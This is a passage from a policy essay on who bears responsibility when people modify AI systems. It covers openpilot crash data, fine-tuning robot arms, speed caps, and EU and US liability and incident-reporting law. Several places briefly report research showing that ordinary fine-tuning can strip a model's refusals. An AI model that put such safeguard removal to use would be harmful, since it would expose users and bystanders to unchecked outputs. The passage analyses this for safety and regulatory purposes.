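Nobody can tell yet how modifying a driving system affects safety. Du reports that Comma's website shows more than 400 million miles of use. Three deaths over that distance come to 0.75 per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of about 1.2 for all driving. But people mostly use driver assistance on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads. The mileage also covers many years, while the crashes with published dates all happened within ten months of each other. There may be earlier deaths that nobody linked to the device. With only two fatal crashes on record, one more or one fewer would change the death rate a lot.

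Cars with factory-fitted systems have hit stationary vehicles too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Fords using BlueCruise, the manufacturer's hands-free system. In one, in San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died.

Established companies can also be slow to hear of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators contacted the company. It had a data link to its cars but hadn't set it up to report crashes.

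NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and publishes the reports. Home-built insulin systems have nothing as good, but NHTSA's data has the same kinds of gaps as MAUDE. NHTSA cautions in the notes to its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* data that reports may be incomplete or unverified and that a company's access to crash data affects what it reports. It also says the counts can't be used to compare manufacturers, because they aren't adjusted for the number of cars or the miles driven. Lambert found only four of the five Comma reports in the public data. The missing one probably concerns the second fatal crash, about which almost nothing is known.

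### Teaching a robot arm at home

People who modify robots have begun to change the learned model directly. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and produces movements. One of the easiest to try is SmolVLA, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025 as part of its open-source robotics project, LeRobot. It has 450 million weights, few enough to fine-tune on a single graphics processor. Many hobbyists use it with the SO-101, a desktop arm made from 3D-printed parts and six small motors.

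The user first builds two arms, then moves one by hand while the other copies it and cameras record the scene. Each recording pairs the images and an instruction, such as "put the cube in the box", with the joint positions at every moment. Hugging Face's guide recommends about 50 recordings, for example ten from each of five starting positions, and reports that 25 were too few. Fine-tuning the model on these recordings takes about four hours on a data-centre processor. When the model runs, it uses camera images to generate a short series of movements, the arm carries them out, and the process repeats with new images.

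Losing refusals is a smaller worry here than with a chatbot, because SmolVLA produces only movements and wasn't trained to refuse requests. Larger systems, in which a language model decides what the robot should do, can refuse, though the open-weight models that Nakao and Takemoto tested often didn't.

More immediately, a tuned arm may work well only in the conditions of its 50 recordings. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) examined models that researchers had fine-tuned on a standard set of simulated household tasks. Their success rate fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm. The models also largely ignored the wording of the instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a similar study, found that models kept making the same grasping movement after researchers replaced the target object with something else.

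These experiments took place in simulation and measured failed tasks, not injuries, but they suggest what could go wrong at home. If a user nudges the camera while dusting, the robot may behave differently afterward. An arm that reaches for where the cup used to be will do so even if someone's hand is there. If none of the recordings includes a hand, the model has had no chance to learn to stop for one.

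There seems to be no documented injury from a robot fine-tuned by its owner. This is unsurprising for desktop arms, which are light and weak and usually have their owners standing nearby. We can infer little from this about what will happen when people fine-tune heavier machines that move around a home.

### Limits on speed and force

Robot builders can limit a robot's movements without involving the model. LeRobot has an optional cap on how far a single command may move each motor. With a cap of 5 degrees and 30 commands a second, a joint can turn at roughly 150 degrees per second, which moves the tip of a 40-centimetre arm at about 1 metre per second. Industrial robots are usually limited to a quarter of that speed while someone programs them from inside the safety fence. To match that limit, the user would need a cap of about 1.2 degrees.

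Fine-tuning can't alter this cap, so it still limits the robot when a model is badly trained. But a person who edits the program can remove it, and LeRobot leaves it off unless the user turns it on. A limit stored in the motor is harder to bypass by accident. LeRobot uses one to halve the maximum turning force of the SO-101's gripper, mainly to avoid burning out the motor, though the lower force is also safer for people's fingers.

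Industrial robots also have an emergency-stop button, wired so that it works even if the control program has crashed. On a hobby arm such as the SO-101, the nearest equivalent is unplugging it. Without power, the SO-101's joints go slack and the arm falls, along with whatever it is holding. This doesn't matter with a plastic cube, but it would with a pan of hot oil. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when its motors switch off, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In these cases, a safe stop has to be a controlled movement, such as lowering the pan or crouching, which requires working software.

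A robot can do some dangerous things slowly and gently, such as putting the wrong tablets in a pill box or laying a tea towel on a hot hob. With an insulin pump, the danger is the dose, which the pump can measure by counting units. A robot's motor can measure how hard it is pushing, but that measurement is the same for the right tablets and the wrong ones. So the owner has to limit what the robot can reach, by locking the medicines away or bolting the arm to a bench across the kitchen from the hob.

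## Who is responsible for a modified AI system, and who reports its failures?

Suppose the owner of a retrained robot arm forgets to lock the medicines away, and the arm gives a visitor the wrong tablets. The visitor will want compensation, and other owners need to hear about the failure. The law often makes one person responsible for paying and another for reporting, and for many modified systems nobody has to report anything.

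The European Union has the most detailed rules, but its laws use different tests and start on different dates. This is how they stand in early December 2026:

| Rules | Who takes on a maker's duties by modifying? | What about own-use modification? | When do they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Anyone who substantially modifies one, or turns another system into one | No exemption in the article on modifiers | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
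| AI Act, general-purpose models | A modifier who uses more than about a third of the original training compute | Exempt in practice, because the threshold is so high | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially | Not covered | To products supplied after December 8, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Anyone who substantially modifies a machine | Exempt, unless the user is a professional | From January 20, 2027 |

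### Turning a chatbot into a loan officer

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or evaluates people's creditworthiness. The provider must assess the risks, test the system, document how it works and monitor it after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, someone else becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

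*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a modification as substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the purpose the provider assessed.

A lender that fine-tunes a general chatbot to judge loan applications would therefore become a provider. This seems right, because the lender knows what the model is for, and Seth and colleagues found that training on loan decisions can make a model more willing to justify discrimination. A clinic whose model only drafts appointment letters probably wouldn't become a provider, because drafting such letters isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

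The chatbot's developer is then no longer the provider of the lender's version, but it must still help by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these amendments, lets authorities fine a developer that refuses.

The developer has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many developers will probably put that in their terms. A lender that goes ahead anyway has all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

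The Act's definition of a deployer, its word for a user, leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But the article on modifiers has no such exception, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Read literally, the Act could require a person with epilepsy to have a quality-management system if they retrained the AI in a certified seizure alarm, even only for themselves. No authority is likely to insist on that, but the law should make clear that it isn't required.

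The Commission could do so in its guidelines on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June. CERRE stresses that AI systems change frequently, so companies need a clear test too.

### One third of the original compute

The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the threshold for these rules at 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) used in training, for models that can generate language or certain other content.

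Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They have to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The usual estimate is

> training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer works out how to change the weights. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a user fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words:

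> original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
>
> threshold = one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
>
> user's run = 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is 500,000 times the compute used in the user's run. Someone who repeated the run every day would need almost 1,400 years to reach it, even if the runs were added together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines leave open whether repeated runs count together. It also notes that compute is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could treat a smaller change as a new model.

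Users often can't find out how much compute a developer used, but they can instead compare their run with a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives both figures. The user in the example would still have used only about 1/8,000 of the lower figure.

A high compute threshold makes sense for paperwork, because a hobbyist can't describe 15 trillion tokens that somebody else collected. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that even a modifier above the threshold is responsible only for the modification. But the amount of compute used to change a model doesn't show how dangerous the change is. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a single training pass through everyday examples. A person who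 did the same to a downloaded model and posted the result would almost certainly have no duties as a model provider.

### How much modification is "significant"?

The AI Act's newest ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Unlike the compute threshold, the ban divides responsibility according to how hard the harmful change is to make.

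A developer breaks the rule by releasing a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule by using a system to make the material, whether or not the developer's safeguards were adequate.

This is a sensible way to divide the blame, because a developer should block simple tricks but can't be held responsible for everything a determined person does to a copy. But the amending law doesn't define "significant". Fine-tuning with a small adapter can take a few hours on a single processor. If that counts as significant, the developer of an open-weight model has done enough once its safeguards hold up against ordinary prompts. If it doesn't, the developer would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which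 nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The law's preamble suggests some leniency, because it calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases.

The ban on use applies to deployers, so it does not seem to cover someone acting privately at home. Criminal law has to cover that person instead.

### Compensation after an injury

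A person who has already been hurt can claim under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). It lets victims claim from the manufacturer of a defective product, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

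Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part they didn't change. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a wheelchair with a new motor, but harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because training may have changed every weight slightly and nobody can point to the part that failed. The best evidence might come from giving the original model the same request many times. If it gives the same harmful answer about as often as the fine-tuned model does, the fine-tuning probably wasn't the cause.

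The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a tuned model for free is probably exempt, if courts treat weights as software. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the volunteer's model into something it sells.

The directive doesn't cover the owner of the robot arm either, because the owner supplied it to nobody. The visitor who took the wrong tablets can still sue the owner under national law, because the directive leaves fault-based claims in place. But the visitor has to prove the owner was careless, and may win and still get nothing if the owner has no money or insurance. A loan applicant who suffers discrimination also has no claim under the directive, since it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

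Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until it catches up. Products already on the market also stay under the old rules, although substantially modifying one after the start date may bring it under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

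### An exemption for people who modify their own machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has the clearest rule on own-use modification. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, who must assess its safety and declare that it complies. But "a non-professional user" who modifies their own machine for their own use is exempt.

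A change, including a digital one, is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining a robot to fold towels differently would rarely qualify, but retraining it to work at twice the speed beside people might, if it then needed a new sensor to stop it when someone came close.

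The exemption does not apply to machines used for work, so a self-employed carpenter who makes such a change to a workshop robot takes on a manufacturer's full duties. It spares other owners the manufacturer's paperwork but does not protect them from claims by people they injure.

The regulation counts people who build a machine for their own use as manufacturers, but the exemption mentions only modification, which is probably an oversight. A hobbyist who prints and assembles a desktop arm could therefore have more duties than one who buys a finished arm and makes it more dangerous.

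The machinery regulation doesn't cover cars, so it doesn't apply to openpilot, and it excludes many household appliances that come under electrical safety law. It became more important for other robots in July 2026, when the EU moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. This change benefits people who retrain their own robots, because they get the machinery exemption instead of falling under the AI Act's article on modifiers, which has no exemption.

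### Altered products in American courts

In the United States, state product liability law decides most claims, and courts have long dealt with altered products. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed in the machine. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer wasn't liable because a substantial alteration after the sale had caused the injury.

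The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a shop worker lost a hand in a meat grinder with its guard removed. It ruled that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of such a change. Other states protect manufacturers less. In California, for example, a manufacturer may remain liable for a modification it could have foreseen.

If courts apply these ideas to AI, a user who deliberately removes a model's refusals will have trouble blaming the developer. A user who removes them by accident has a better argument, especially if the developer knew that ordinary fine-tuning could do this and didn't warn users. But courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product.

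New state laws on AI safety mainly cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

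SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 70-billion-weight model in the example took about one-sixteenth of that to train, so neither its developer nor the user who tuned it would have duties under the law for that model.

Even above the threshold, a modified copy would rarely trigger a report. SB 53's list of critical incidents includes an unauthorized modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but a modification is authorized if the developer published the weights under a licence that allows changes. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but one person poisoned by a chatbot's advice is well below the minimum, which is a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

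### Who has to report a private copy?

The EU requires reports of much smaller harms. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 if somebody died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include major damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

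Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report serious incidents, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, providers have little or nothing to report. The Commission published a draft reporting form for comment with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident". A dangerous fault that someone catches in time therefore needs no report.

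Once the rules apply, a lender whose tuned model discriminates will have to report the failure, because the lender is the provider. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that only providers have this duty. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, but under a separate article.

Suppose a man fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, and his sister follows its advice and takes a dangerous mixture of drugs. He isn't a provider, since the model isn't high-risk and his run was far below the compute threshold. The original developer has to report the case only if its model is among the most powerful, and it would first have to hear about it. A doctor may treat the sister without asking which model she used. The brother knows the most, but he has no duty to report and a good reason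 to keep quiet.

### What the databases capture

Several public databases collect AI incidents, though no law requires anyone to report to them. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, where editors turn news stories and public submissions into entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has its own monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news.

These databases work best for events that make the news. They can capture cases like the Louisiana crash, in which a car running modified driving software hit a police car, but not cases like the sister's poisoning. Like MAUDE, they also can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

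AI incident databases aren't designed for modified systems. An entry in the AI Incident Database names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed, but has no separate place for someone who changed the system between development and deployment. If a tuned copy of a well-known model hurts someone, a reader may blame the original developer. Readers may also mistake several accidents caused by one faulty adapter for unrelated failures of different products.

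Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. California's SB 53 adopts part of this idea by requiring a way for the public to report critical incidents. But the threshold for a critical incident is so high that hardly anyone will have one to report.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern. Such a centre would be especially useful for modified models, because a flaw in one popular model may be present in hundreds of versions made by other people, and no single developer can contact them all.

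Aviation encourages reporting by reducing the fear of punishment. American pilots who break a rule by accident can send a confidential report to NASA within 10 days and usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so the system mostly collects near misses, which the EU's reporting rules leave out. Similar protection might persuade a person to report a tuned model's dangerous advice before anyone follows it. It shouldn't take away an injured person's right to compensation.

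A useful report would identify the original model and include the adapter, the settings, any filter, and the request and answer that caused the harm. Investigators could then run the request many times on both the original and the tuned model, because the same request can produce different answers. This makes some AI failures much easier to investigate than the insulin overdose of 2019, which nobody could repeat. The obstacle is privacy, since the request may contain medical details and an adapter can reveal some of its training data.

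### Developer, distributor or user?

The case for holding the original developer responsible is that the developer has the most money and expertise, and can protect every later copy with one improvement. The argument is strongest for a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers, because the company can test each tuned model and switch it off.

The case for holding the developer responsible is much weaker once people have downloaded the weights, because the developer can't see what they do or recall their copies. If it had to pay for every harm, it would have good reason to stop releasing weights, and the te reo Māori broadcaster and the therapist with confidential notes would lose models they need. It would be fairer to require the developer to measure how easily ordinary fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards, publish the result, and supply tests that users can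 run after fine-tuning.

The case for holding the distributor of a modified version responsible is stronger than current law reflects. The distributor knows what changed and can test it once for thousands of users, who usually can't tell what the training removed. But in the EU, a volunteer who posts a tuned model usually falls below the compute threshold and outside the liability directive.

Heavy duties on distributors would be a mistake here too, because volunteers would stop sharing useful work or post it anonymously, and anyone who wanted to spread a dangerous model would ignore the rules. But naming the original model, describing the training data and publishing the results of a standard safety test would take distributors little effort. Websites that host models could require this once a version passes, say, 1,000 downloads, and could warn everyone who downloaded it if someone found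 a serious fault.

Users chose the change and know how they use the result, so they should normally answer for harm to other people. The main objection is that a user may not know that fine-tuning weakened the model, and may not have the money to pay a victim. Compulsory insurance can ensure that victims are paid when the harm comes from a car or another machine that could badly injure a bystander, much as Germany requires insurance for wheelchairs built to go faster than 6 km/h. It would work poorly for chatbots, because an insurer would struggle to set a price for everything a model might write. Someone who tunes a model only to tidy their own notes should not have to buy insurance or report failures.
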